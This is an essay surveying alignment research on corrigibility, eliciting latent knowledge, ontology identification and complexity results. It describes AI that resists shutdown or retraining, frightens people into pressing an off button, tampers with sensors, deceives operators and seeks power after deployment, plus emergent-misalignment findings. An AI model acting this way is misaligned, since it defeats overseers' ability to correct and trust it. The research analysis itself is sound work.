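Potham and Harms think corrigibility is much simpler than human values, which people often can't put into words and which change with the context. They expect this simplicity to help corrigibility survive as models become more capable, and they propose testing this expectation on models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Harms compares training to throwing darts at a map of possible goals. A simple goal covers more of the map, so an inaccurate throw has a better chance of landing on it or nearby. An almost corrigible AI would then let people correct its goal toward full corrigibility, whereas most goals give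 an AI a reason to resist changes to them.

A reader objected that a corrigible AI has to obey instructions, and that obeying them well involves all the complexity of human preferences. Harms replied that obedience follows from the goal and isn't part of its definition. An AI might build complicated machines because they are useful, even though they aren't part of its goal. Similarly, an AI that wants to empower its principal has a reason to learn what she means. This is a plausible answer to the argument from value-laden concepts, because a short goal can give an AI reason to learn many facts. But the AI needs some understanding of "principal" and "empower" before it can start, and those words could hide more than they seem to, as with Armstrong's yellow light.

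Yudkowsky also suspects that corrigibility has a simple core, as Christiano notes in a postscript to his post, but he thinks training is unlikely to find it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints material that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls corrigibility "anti-natural". An AI becomes good at solving problems by learning to get around obstacles, and for most goals, a programmer who wants to change the goal is an obstacle. Yudkowsky has compared training for corrigibility to training a machine that already knows arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The exception is short to describe, but it conflicts with everything else the machine has learned. By contrast, language models easily learn English irregular verbs from ordinary text, even though a full list of them is long.

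Corrigibility may also have a short description only in English. The reprinted material describes attempts to specify an AI that pursues one utility function, U₁, until someone presses a button, and then pursues another, U₂. U₁ might reward following instructions, and U₂ might reward shutting down cleanly. An AI that maximises U₁ will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button, because it would score lower on U₁ afterwards. A natural fix is to give the AI a single utility function, V, which equals U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does.

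Suppose the AI expects to score 80 if it keeps working and 100 if it shuts down (the numbers are invented). An AI that maximises V will then try to get someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Designers could multiply U₂ by 0.8, so that both options score 80 and the AI has no preference between them. But this balance lasts only until the AI's expected score for working changes. If a setback lowers that score to 50, the AI will want the button pressed again. If the work goes well and the score rises to 90, the AI will resist shutdown.

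MIRI held workshops on this problem, and none of the mathematicians who attended found a good solution. Their failure is some evidence that corrigibility is hard to fit into an AI that maximises one utility function, and weaker evidence about AI that works differently. However, according to the same source, people have put very little effort into the problem compared with a field like string theory. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to write a short, useful specification of corrigibility, and doesn't think people need one. He hopes an AI will learn corrigible habits of reasoning from people who supervise its individual steps. He put the chance that a clean concept of corrigibility exists and would help people analyse AI systems at about 50%. He also granted that learned corrigibility can't protect people if the learning goes wrong.

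These are disagreements about c(X), the difficulty of corrigibility, and they don't decide whether A reduces to X. If Yudkowsky is right, corrigibility could still be difficult without being hard in the technical sense, as factoring probably is. A corrigible AI could even be harder to build than one with good values, which would have no exception to maintain. Yudkowsky's view fits badly with Armstrong's argument from 2018. Armstrong thinks strong corrigibility is difficult because it contains most of human values, while Yudkowsky thinks it is difficult even though its core is much simpler than human values. Anyone who uses both to show that corrigibility is as hard as full alignment has to explain how its core can be so simple.

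Experiments could test part of this. Harms has pointed out that nobody has published a demonstration of anti-naturality, and that it should be visible in simple agents, such as one whose only goal is to switch itself off. If becoming more capable pushes AI away from goals like that, training should have trouble preserving them. But in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal. The experiment in which Claude resisted retraining doesn't settle the question, because Claude had other values to protect, and Harms would expect such a model to resist.

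## Would an honest AI be enough for full alignment?

Asking an oracle for a design, or a corrigible AI for a guide, helps only if the answer reflects what the AI believes. Some researchers therefore hope that making an AI honest would solve most of full alignment. If people could rely on an AI's answers about what its plans would lead to, they could reject the disastrous ones. Others think that nobody can make a very capable AI honest without solving much of alignment first. As with corrigibility, both are claims of hardness, but they need different evidence.

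### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes the most detailed case for the hopeful view. The report describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

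Some sequences would produce a good video and a bad outcome. For example, the AI might tamper with the camera and then let a thief take the diamond. The predictor could hardly predict the video without working out what would happen in the room, so its internal calculations should include, in some form, the information that the diamond will be gone. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting at such information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. They propose training another part, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

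People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

- The "direct translator" converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor keeps a huge list of positions and what is at each one, the translator finds the diamond on the list and checks whether its position is inside the vault.
- The "human simulator" takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

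In the training cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters agree. When someone fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, from Astral Codex Ten, explains that training like this doesn't favor an AI that tells the truth over one that tells people what they think is true. Mistakes in the training data favor the simulator. If people mislabel one case in a thousand, the simulator can match all thousand labels, while the translator's correct answer to the mislabeled case is scored as wrong.

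Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however the predictor thinks, so they test each idea by imagining a case in which it fails. One idea is to penalise a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The translator needs only the diamond's position, while the simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes later. But suppose a thief disables the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has disabled it, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet that he will steal it. A reporter that says "safe" once either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain can therefore answer sooner than the translator, but its answer will be wrong.

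The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but most proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered. This is some evidence that ELK is difficult in the ordinary sense. Christiano put the chance that anyone can solve it in the worst case at about 50%.

### What honest answers leave out

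Christiano and colleagues describe ELK as "much narrower" than alignment, but they think it may contain most of what makes alignment hard. They illustrate this with Cakey, an AI that becomes extremely intelligent by learning to bake delicious cakes, then seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 out of 10. They want Cakey's skills without building Cakey. In their proposal, people would search for instructions that let a person with AI assistants bake equally well, then use ELK to find out what the model of the world behind those instructions implies about things people care about, such as whether anyone dies. People would then score possible futures, and developers would train a new AI on the scores.

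In the report's view, ELK accounts for much of the difficulty of this plan. The report does not speak of reductions, but in the inequality c(A) ≤ c(X) + t, its claim is that c(X) makes up much of the total. The rest, t, still covers a lot. Someone who had an honest AI and wanted a fully aligned one would also need:

1. a way to search for actions worth asking about;
2. questions that people can put into words and that cover everything important;
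3. a judgement about which outcomes are good;
4. an AI that acts on this judgement, and continues to when nobody is watching.

The search for a plan can turn up one that makes an honest AI's answers unreliable. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that permanently tampers with every sensor so that they show what they would have shown if the AI had done nothing. The real diamond then makes no difference to the video, so an efficient predictor could stop tracking it and use the same variable for the diamond in the fake video. A direct translator would read that variable and report that the diamond was in the vault, wherever it really was. People could catch this plan by asking whether anyone had tampered with the sensors. But another plan might build a second AI, smarter than the predictor, that will somehow keep the video looking normal. The predictor might not work out how, so people would have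 to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. There may be many more such plans, each needing its own question.

A reader replied that an AI can't betray anyone using knowledge it doesn't have. That is true of the predictor, but the planner, which chooses the actions, may know why it chose them. The examples no longer work if the reporter can also read the planner's calculations, as the post's writer accepted. An honest predictor is therefore not enough if something else in the system chooses the plans.

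People may also lack the concepts to ask the right question. A critic of ARC's report gives the example of a lump of jade kept in a vault in 1763, a century before anyone knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a plan turned the lump from jadeite into nephrite, an honest AI could truthfully say that the jade was still in the vault. The owners would not know to ask about the change, even if they would have preferred jadeite had they known the difference.

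Building an AI that acts on people's judgement is a problem of its own. Christiano and colleagues admit that even if developers carried out the cake plan perfectly, the final AI might behave well in training and seek power once deployed. They expect work on ELK to help, because both problems require a training method that selects an honest system over a dishonest one with the same score, but this doesn't yet show how to construct such a method.

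### Facts and values

An AI can honestly say what it expects to happen without knowing what would be good. Suppose the hospital AI proposes closing a small maternity ward. It can say how many mothers would have to travel further and how many more babies would probably survive. If someone asks whether the plan is good, it may have no opinion, or a mistaken one. Correct answers to questions like this would be enough for full alignment, since a robot could keep asking what to do, but honesty doesn't guarantee correct answers.

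ELK, as Christiano and colleagues define it, covers only factual questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was happening. If people look safe on camera, for instance, the AI should be able to say whether they really are safe or whether actors have taken their place. Christiano and colleagues place "How good are the consequences of this action?" far outside what they hope to solve. Later work from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) keeps the same division. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the problem of telling a safe diamond from one that only appears safe. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* treats such detection as one ingredient of a solution. Another is "something to align to", a function that scores how good outputs are.

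Christiano and colleagues propose a way to get from facts to scores. Suppose Ana can't judge a plan that will affect the world for centuries, but she can judge the next 24 hours. The AI tells her honestly what would happen to her under each plan, and she chooses which version of herself tomorrow she would most trust to decide. She might reject one who had to miss a meal. The AI then predicts whom that future Ana would choose, and so on, through a long series of people who may become much wiser than Ana is now. It takes the action that the last of them would rate highest. The AI doesn't have to foresee their opinions in detail, because it can keep people safe, gather resources for them and wait for them to decide what they want.

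This would turn answers about facts into a standard for choosing actions, but small errors could add up. To use an invented figure, if each choice had a 99.9% chance of going to someone with equally sound judgement, the chance that the first 1,000 choices all did would be only about 37%. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already take this risk, since what they do each day affects who they become. That is fair, but it means the scheme is only as good as the human judgement it relies on.

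Manipulation is a greater danger. In one of their examples, a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement that leads someone, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips. She notices nothing wrong on any single day, and an AI that answers only questions she understands can't explain what the advertisement did. They suggest comparing her with the people she would have become after watching other advertisements that seemed just as harmless. Almost none of those people would care about paperclips, so the AI should distrust the one who does.

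But the majority can also be wrong. For example, if most mixtures of gases slowly drove people mad, sanity would look abnormal under the same comparison. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also favour conditions close to those people are adapted to. They consider the whole scheme a rough illustration and say that questions about what would have happened otherwise may remain open even after someone solves ELK.

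Under Carlsmith's weaker standard of alignment, people could keep judging plans themselves and might not need such a scheme. Honesty about facts would then provide more of what alignment requires than it would if the goal were an AI that people could leave in charge of their hospitals for twenty years.

### Could an honest translator still mislead people?

The critic who gave the jade example argues that even a guarantee of honest translation would not solve ELK. The critic defines an honest translator as one that matches words to parts of the predictor and then reports what those parts imply, without altering anything. The guarantee is not enough because training still has to choose which words match which parts.

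Suppose one variable in the predictor tracks whether the diamond is in the vault, and another tracks whether a diamond appears on the screen. The right dictionary matches "the diamond is in the vault" to the first variable. But if a fake ever fooled the teacher, matching the sentence to the second variable makes more of the teacher's answers true. Training will then select the wrong dictionary. The resulting translator never alters its dictionary's output, yet it gives the same answers as a human simulator.

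In logic, a sentence is true or false under an interpretation, which assigns things to its words. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in a standard logical language is true under some interpretation, and his proof shows how to construct one. The critic fears that a reporter could learn to do something similar, matching words to parts of the predictor in whatever way makes the teacher's next answer true. Gödel's theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular predictor has enough parts for this, but large networks have a great many.

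If honesty means reporting what the AI believes, a translator with the wrong dictionary isn't honest, however faithfully it follows the dictionary. So the argument shows that solving X includes finding the right dictionary, which makes c(X) larger, but not that an honest AI would fall short of full alignment. The critic suggests training the reporter to imitate experts who study the insides of networks, and following how each of the predictor's concepts develops during training.

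### Does honesty require human values?

Finding the right dictionary might itself depend on values. *Implications of automated ontology identification* tries to show this with a hypothetical method that produces a reporter which never says yes when the right answer is no, and which correctly says yes in at least one case that people can't label.

Suppose people can label plans for the vault that use a single machine, and the new reporter correctly approves a plan that uses two. People can add that plan to the training data, train another reporter, and repeat. As long as they can keep finding suitable predictors, the process stops only when the reporter is right in every case, including cases so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them. How people revise a concept depends on what they want it for, so the right answers in those cases depend on people's values.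 The puzzle in the post is where the information about values came from, since the training data contained only facts about the vault.

Its best example is a surgical plan that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. So an AI that has learned what "healthy" means from ordinary dogs seems to need to know what people value in dogs to tell that this change matters and that turning the dog to face the other way doesn't.

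Readers objected that repeating the process cannot create information that wasn't in the original data. The writer agreed that the repetition seems absurd, and presented this as a reason to doubt that any method could meet both conditions, but the post contains no formal proof. Other readers suggested that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases, and that a planner could then choose only plans with clear answers. Christiano and colleagues take a similar view, arguing that if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. The writer argues in the post that recognising which cases are strange also takes some knowledge of values.

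The dog example can also support the opposite conclusion. If someone asks whether the dog will be able to eat, an honest AI needs the concepts "dog" and "eat" to say no, but it doesn't need to know why anyone would care. Values become important when nobody thinks to ask and the AI has to decide which of millions of facts to volunteer. An AI may therefore need to know few human values to answer truthfully, but many to ensure that it never leaves people with a false impression. Even then, as with corrigibility, it would only have to know these values, not act on them.

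*Truth and advantage* gives a different reason to think that honesty requires full alignment. An AI with goals can often achieve them better by deceiving its operators. Developers could change the situation so that deception no longer helps, keep the AI from noticing that it helps, or stop the AI from acting on that knowledge. The post calls the first option "alignment-complete" and objects to the second because truths are too interconnected to hide one of them from an intelligent system.

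This supports hardness for only one way of making an AI honest. The reporter in ARC's scheme is meant to translate a predictor's knowledge and need not have any goals that a lie could serve. And if even a fully aligned AI would sometimes have reason to lie, "complete" is the wrong word, because full alignment would not provide the honesty that the first option requires.

### When damage to one property spreads

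Experiments on language models have found that damaging one good property can damage others. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on unrelated tasks rose from 0% to about 20%, an effect researchers call "emergent misalignment".

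*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that training on narrow sets of bad examples also made models more dishonest in general. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* reports that honest behaviour can fall by more than 20% when as little as 1% of the training samples are misaligned. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that even subtle errors in training data on mathematics, coding or medicine made models more deceptive outside those fields. Honesty also fell when models trained on the conversations that biased users preferred. These were controlled experiments on a few subjects, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of training.

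Honesty and the rest of alignment can change together because they share a cause, even if they are separate problems. One proposed explanation of emergent misalignment is that a model maintains something like a character, and that training on bad examples shifts the whole character. Even then, repairing honesty might not repair the rest, just as a medicine that stops a flu patient's cough need not lower the fever. The tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* could not settle this, because they counted a repair as successful if honesty scores recovered, without checking effects on abilities such as following instructions.

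Some properties can change without changing others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before it was trained on incorrect answers, this model scored 7% on misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Afterward it was broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as models that had first received safety training. So training a model to refuse harmful requests neither caused nor prevented the broad misalignment.

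Training for one good property can harm another. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which tested models on 940 items, argues that alignment training causes models to depart from their assigned task without saying so. A model that does this may be trying to avoid harm, but it is less open with its user than one that refuses outright. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* predicts that teaching models to deny having preferences may make them less truthful about themselves in general, if the denials are false. This is a prediction based on experiments on emergent misalignment, not a result.

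Stronger evidence would come from training a model only to be honest and finding that it also became fairer, more careful and more willing to accept correction. Developers would have good reason to use such a method. But the result would show only what one kind of training does to one kind of model, whereas a reduction requires a way for people to use an honest AI to build an aligned one, whatever made it honest. The reduction would have to work even for the predictor in the vault, which could answer every question truthfully and have no conduct of its own to improve.

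## Is translating between human and machine concepts the whole of alignment?

Before an AI can answer honestly, someone has to match human words to the right parts of its model of the world. This task is called ontology identification, and some alignment researchers think it contains most of the difficulty of full alignment. Some argue that every alignment scheme needs this translation. Others argue that people with a good enough translation could use it to solve the rest of alignment. Only the second claim, if true, would make ontology identification as hard as full alignment.

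### The diamond maximiser

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given an absurdly large computer. He measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons. He chose this goal because it is crisply defined and involves no human values, so any remaining difficulty must come from something other than a vague goal or the complexity of human values.

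One remaining task is to connect the definition to the AI's own model of the world. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their AI represents each atom as a token with a number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. To measure diamond, it counts the tokens numbered 6 whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. This works as long as every hypothesis the AI considers describes a world of indivisible atoms.

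Then the AI sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A person would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would keep counting diamonds. The AI can't do this, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what its webcam shows. It therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, and nobody can predict what it would do as a result.

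Even if the AI could believe in nuclei, somebody would still have to tell it how to attach its old goal to its new model. Suppose it gave nuclear physics a 99% chance and the giant computer 1% (the numbers are invented). Without that instruction, it would find no tokens of type 6 in the nuclear world, so every action would score zero there, and the 1% chance of the giant computer would determine everything it did. Arbital calls attaching the old goal to the new model "utility rebinding" and reports that nobody had proposed even a candidate formula for it. The problem can also arise without new physics, since the AI may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

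Yudkowsky doesn't discuss completeness here, but his example is a reason to doubt hardness. Someone who solved the rebinding problem for diamonds could build an AI that kept making diamond whatever it learned about physics, and it would take hospitals apart for their carbon. The AI would be no closer to full alignment even though the translation was correct.

A defender of hardness could answer that translating one word doesn't solve ontology identification, because people use many concepts, including "what we would endorse". If ontology identification has to cover that concept too, solving it would bring people much closer to full alignment. But then it is hard because it is so broad, as with the oracle that answers every question. Most of the difficulty would come from that one concept, and the thousands of concepts like "diamond" would add little.

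The line between the two kinds of entry isn't sharp. Once the AI knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, but the programmers in the story didn't know about neutrons and left no instructions about them. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People can know every relevant fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee.

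A partial remedy would be to rebind the goal to the clear cases, such as ordinary carbon, and ask the programmers about the rest. The AI would then have to find the programmers in its new model, and it could have the same trouble with them. ("Programmers are made of carbon atoms, but all I can find are quantum fields.")

Christiano commented that he doubted making diamonds was much easier than the real problem. A reader of Arbital's article thought the difficulty was mostly an artefact of the example, because such a simple goal tempts people to write the AI's model of the world by hand. An AI that had learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same method to work out what the word refers to under a new theory of physics. If that is right, ontology identification may be fairly easy. Someone would still have to show that the method keeps the intended meaning and doesn't drift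 to one that only looks the same to people.

### Does every alignment scheme need a translation?

The usual argument that alignment requires translation starts by imagining that researchers have written down what people value. They have a function U that gives a score to any state of the world described in human concepts, so a state in which patients are in pain scores low. The hospital AI, however, describes the world with thousands of unlabelled variables, and U can't score those. The researchers need a translation, τ, that turns a state in the AI's terms into a state in human terms. The AI can then score any state s it predicts:

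U_AI(s) = U(τ(s)).

Better psychology would not remove the need for τ, because even a perfect account of human values would be stated in human concepts rather than the AI's. An alignment scheme may also rely on a translation without mentioning it. If people train an AI by rating videos of its actions, their ratings depend on what they think each video shows. The scheme then uses a τ that maps a video to what viewers would believe, as the human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues does. Supporters of the argument conclude that anyone who proposes an alignment scheme should explain how it gets a better τ than that, or why it doesn't need one.

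One reply was that the people giving these ratings might care about the real diamond but be bad at judging from a video whether it is still there. The faulty translation then becomes a human error, which a good enough model of human error would correct. This is true, but the model would have to include knowledge of when the video and the room differ, so the original problem becomes part of modeling human error.

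If every successful scheme contains a correct τ, then full alignment requires ontology identification. This establishes membership, but it doesn't tell us what people could do with τ alone. They would still lack U and an AI that acts on it. *The Pointers Problem*, a post about how to direct an AI at human values, treats the mismatch between human and machine concepts as one obstacle among several. Another is that people can't evaluate options well enough for an AI simply to maximise their evaluations. There are also arguments that standard machine learning can't extract a person's values from any amount of her behaviour. Even a perfect τ would leave both difficulties in place.

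Even the case for membership has gaps, because its supporters accept several ways around translation. Developers could use an AI only for tasks whose results people can judge correctly from what they see. That avoids translation, but it doesn't produce an AI that could run hospitals without supervision, so it doesn't solve alignment without solving translation. Or developers could train a simulation of people and leave the translation to the simulated people, but then the simulated people solve the translation problem.

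Imitation is a more serious exception. An AI could learn to do what a particular person would do, with no goal stated in her concepts or its own. If imitation could produce a fully aligned AI, people would have solved alignment without finding a translation between human and machine concepts. However, imitation works well only if the person could have come to understand the world as well as the AI does, and for a very capable AI she probably couldn't. Corrigible AI may be another partial exception. A supporter of the necessity argument was less sure that the argument applied to corrigible AI, and a reader guessed that it applied much less, since an AI in the basin of corrigibility could do the obvious thing without a full account of human values.

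A sceptic asked what anyone gains by thinking about the translation problem separately. The sceptic noted that every AI is also subject to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it computes a function with a given property. Yet nobody has learned how to build an AI from that theorem. The sceptic added that many NP-hard problems are easy in the typical case. The reply was that the right translation might also arise by default, without a special method, if ordinary training on questions people can answer happened to produce a reporter that translates the AI's knowledge correctly.

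The person who suggested this thought it would be dangerous to rely on. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, roughly, no learning method beats any other when averaged over all conceivable problems. Researchers can ignore these theorems because they have seen learning work on many real problems. They have no such record of success in translating the concepts of an AI that knows more than they do.

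If correct translation arises by default, every fully aligned AI will have it, so membership holds. But c(X) would be close to zero, and by the inequality c(A) ≤ c(X) + t, nearly all the work of full alignment would lie in t, the work that remains after translation. So the more optimistic people are about translation, the less reason they have to call it the core of alignment, unless they also think alignment as a whole is easy.

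Researchers also disagree about whether to work on translation first if every solution to alignment must address it. Some think its necessity is a good reason to start there. Others reply that if any solution to the larger problem of inferring people's goals will deal with concepts along the way, solving a special case separately first matters little. Neither position depends on translation being enough to solve alignment.

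### Pointing a search at the right concept

The alignment researcher John Wentworth comes closer to that claim in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He imagines that researchers have excellent interpretability tools, which let them read and edit what goes on inside a network. He also makes two assumptions about the AI:

- Natural abstractions: the AI's internal concepts roughly match human ones, because different minds that learn about the same world tend to arrive at similar concepts.
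- Retargetable search: the AI finds its plans with a general-purpose search process, which would work just as well for a different goal.

The researchers could then align the AI in three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to aim at, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it looks for plans that score well on that concept.

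Suppose the hospital AI has learned to search for plans that inspectors will rate highly. Its model of the world also contains a concept of what patients want, because it needs one to predict complaints. The researchers find this concept and connect it to the search in place of the ratings, without ever having to write down what patients want.

Wentworth calls this "a true reduction of the problem", but he doesn't say that it reduces full alignment to translation alone. It removes the problem of inner alignment, which is making an AI pursue the goal its developers chose. It leaves outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that would turn out well, so if the researchers connected the search to "diamond", they would get a diamond maximiser. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express in the AI's terms than "human values". He also says the method isn't robust enough to try on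 a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

Wentworth's assumption about natural abstractions may fail for the concepts that alignment depends on. The discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, which is about where Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree, presents the opposing view that an AI's concepts will resemble ours mainly in the parts that only predict the natural world. On this view, human values and corrigibility are "reflective" concepts, meaning that their boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. For example, people call a subject easy to understand if it is easy for someone like them. An AI might instead sort problems into seven categories according to the kind of method that solves them, and have no concept that corresponds to "easy". If this is right, researchers could find "diamond" inside the AI but not "what people would endorse".

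Readers argued more about the search. One critic pointed out that an AI limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It may compare ten, or a million, and most of the intelligence then goes into coming up with them. If the hospital AI has learned to think of ten plans that would all impress an inspector, giving its search a new target will only make it pick the one of those ten that is best for patients.

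Wentworth answered that much of what guides a search doesn't depend on the goal. For example, it helps when finding a route through a maze to know the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls, and this distance can be calculated between any two points in the maze. Another reader gave Stockfish, a chess program, as a counterexample. Stockfish searches, but it plays well because of very specialised rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were about pawns instead, those rules and its table of solved endgames would be useless.

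People seem to show that general search is possible. Wentworth listed jobs a colleague had done over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The critic doubted that anyone could redirect an adult by editing his brain. Wentworth thought such an edit would basically work, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human, because most people act from habit most of the time.

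They came closer to agreeing when Wentworth explained that the search would call itself on smaller problems and that researchers would change only the outermost goal. The critic accepted that an AI could be built this way, but still expected real systems to depend more on habits suited to their training tasks.

Their disagreement is about t. If Wentworth is right, people who have the translation need only choose a target and do some rewiring. If the critic is right, they would also have to retrain the AI to think of good plans for its new goal, and that training could bring back the inner alignment problem. The tools could also fail, because an AI that already had other goals might try to hide them. Wentworth suggests retargeting the search repeatedly during training, before the search is fully formed, which might prevent this.

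### Extending a safe translation step by step

The hypothetical method behind the example of the mirror-image dog leads to a more ambitious claim, that translation would bring knowledge of human values with it. Its reporters never wrongly say yes, and each gets at least one new case right. Its inventors describe how people could repeat it:

1. People label an "easy set" of cases in which they are certain of the answer.
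2. They train a predictor whose internal calculations contain what a reporter would need to go beyond the easy set.
3. The method uses the labels and the predictor to produce a reporter.
4. People add every case the reporter approves to the easy set. The larger set is still free of errors, because the reporter never wrongly says yes.
5. They train a different predictor, perhaps using new sensors, or by having it predict the bottom half of each video frame from the top half. Then they return to step 3.

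Suppose 1,000 plans would keep the diamond safe and people can recognise 100 of them. Each round adds at least one more plan, so after at most 900 rounds the reporters together recognise all 1,000. This assumes people can always find a suitable predictor while any plans remain unrecognised.

In some of those cases, it will be unclear how the concepts in the question apply. One of the inventors had been at a paragliding event where the organisers divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could sensibly have extended the categories to cover this pilot in several ways, and they chose among them according to their goals. A reporter that extended every concept as people would want would seem to need similar knowledge of people's goals.

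As an argument for hardness, this implies that solving ontology identification would provide a great deal of information about human values, perhaps enough to answer most of the questions that full alignment raises. The inventors start from the same if-then statement but find its conclusion absurd, so they doubt the method instead, just as a computer scientist who finds that her new algorithm would prove P = NP usually starts looking for a bug.

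Even if the inventors had proved the method impossible, the proof would apply only to an automatic method that works from a limited set of easy cases and guarantees its answers. They point out that people could still study a network piece by piece and learn which parts correspond to human concepts. That slower kind of ontology identification doesn't lead to the surprising conclusion, so the argument gives no reason to think it is as hard as full alignment.

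### Does the repetition reach every case?

Adding one case per round may never cover every case if there are infinitely many. Suppose the task is to classify whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and people can label only simple essays of up to 100,000 characters. A commenter imagined a method that deletes one blank space from the end of an essay and then tries to classify the rest. Each round extends the method to essays with one more blank at the end. It improves forever without learning to classify a longer essay that ends in a word.

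One of the inventors agreed that they might need a stronger guarantee, such as one that covers a fixed share of the remaining cases each round. At 10% per round, about 0.5% of the cases would remain after 50 rounds. But that assumes much more about what the method can do, and the conclusion is less surprising if the premise already contains most of it.

Small errors would also ruin the process. Another commenter considered a machine with 20 switches, which has about a million possible settings, half of them safe. If each round adds one setting and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a mistake, the chance of labelling them all correctly is less than 1 in 10²²². The inventors suggested training several reporters on different sensors, such as cameras and microphones, and accepting only what all of them approve. If each of two reporters wrongly approved 1% of bad plans, and their errors were independent,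 both would approve only about one bad plan in 10,000. But adding reporters would not help if they were all wrong about the same plans.

With 500 switches, the process could take 2⁴⁹⁹ rounds, or about 10¹⁵⁰. The commenter estimated that the universe could have carried out about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. The inventors replied that the process would still be possible in principle, which is all they need to make the method look suspicious. Showing hardness would also require a limit on the extra work the reduction adds.

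Another objection, which doesn't depend on repetition, involves two communities that label every easy case the same way but disagree about one hard case. The easy cases don't determine which community's labels a reporter trained on them should follow, so it can't safely say yes to the hard one. One of the inventors replied that this would rule out all learning from examples, yet people often learn one another's concepts from very few. They do, but without a guarantee. A child who has seen ten dogs may call a wolf a dog, and the method in the argument must never make that kind of mistake.

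The inventors allowed that the easy cases may contain enough information to settle the hard ones, and that repetition may just be a slow way of extracting it. Some readers thought the extra information came from the premises, especially the assumption that people can always find another suitable predictor. Nobody would grant that assumption for strange cases unless they already believed that the right answers could be found.

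Another reader noticed that the set of cases seems to change during the argument. At the start, it includes only cases where the question has a clear answer, so a plan that grinds the diamond to dust may not belong to it. By the end, the reporters are supposed to handle cases where people would first have to decide what they meant by "diamond" or "vault". The inventors replied that they could not guarantee safety without a right answer in every case. But they can keep the guarantee if they exclude the unclear cases from the start, as their definitions allow. The foreign paraglider is then outside the set until the organisers have decided what to do about such pilots. Repeating the method could at most provide every clear fact about a plan, and people would still have to judge whether the plan was good.

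## What have theorems about the complexity of alignment proved?

None of the arguments about oracles, corrigibility, honesty or translation includes a proof of the kind Cook gave for SAT. A few recent papers do state theorems about alignment, and two of them claim both membership and hardness, but for the problem of checking an AI or its instructions, not for building an aligned AI.

### Can the rules be read consistently?

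*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) considers an AI that has to check whether it has understood its instructions. In Young's example, developers tell an AI to be helpful, be honest and protect privacy, and each term has two possible meanings. "Helpful" could mean giving users what they ask for or serving their best interests. "Honest" could mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" could mean not sharing data or not recording conversations.

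An AI that gives users what they ask for needs a record of the conversation. An AI that corrects misconceptions has to serve users' best interests, because a correction may go against what they asked for. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

The input to the general problem is a statement, a list of its ambiguous terms, two meanings for each term, and constraints on how the meanings combine. The problem is to decide whether the statement accurately describes its own meaning. In Young's proof, the statement is always that at least one interpretation of its terms satisfies every constraint.

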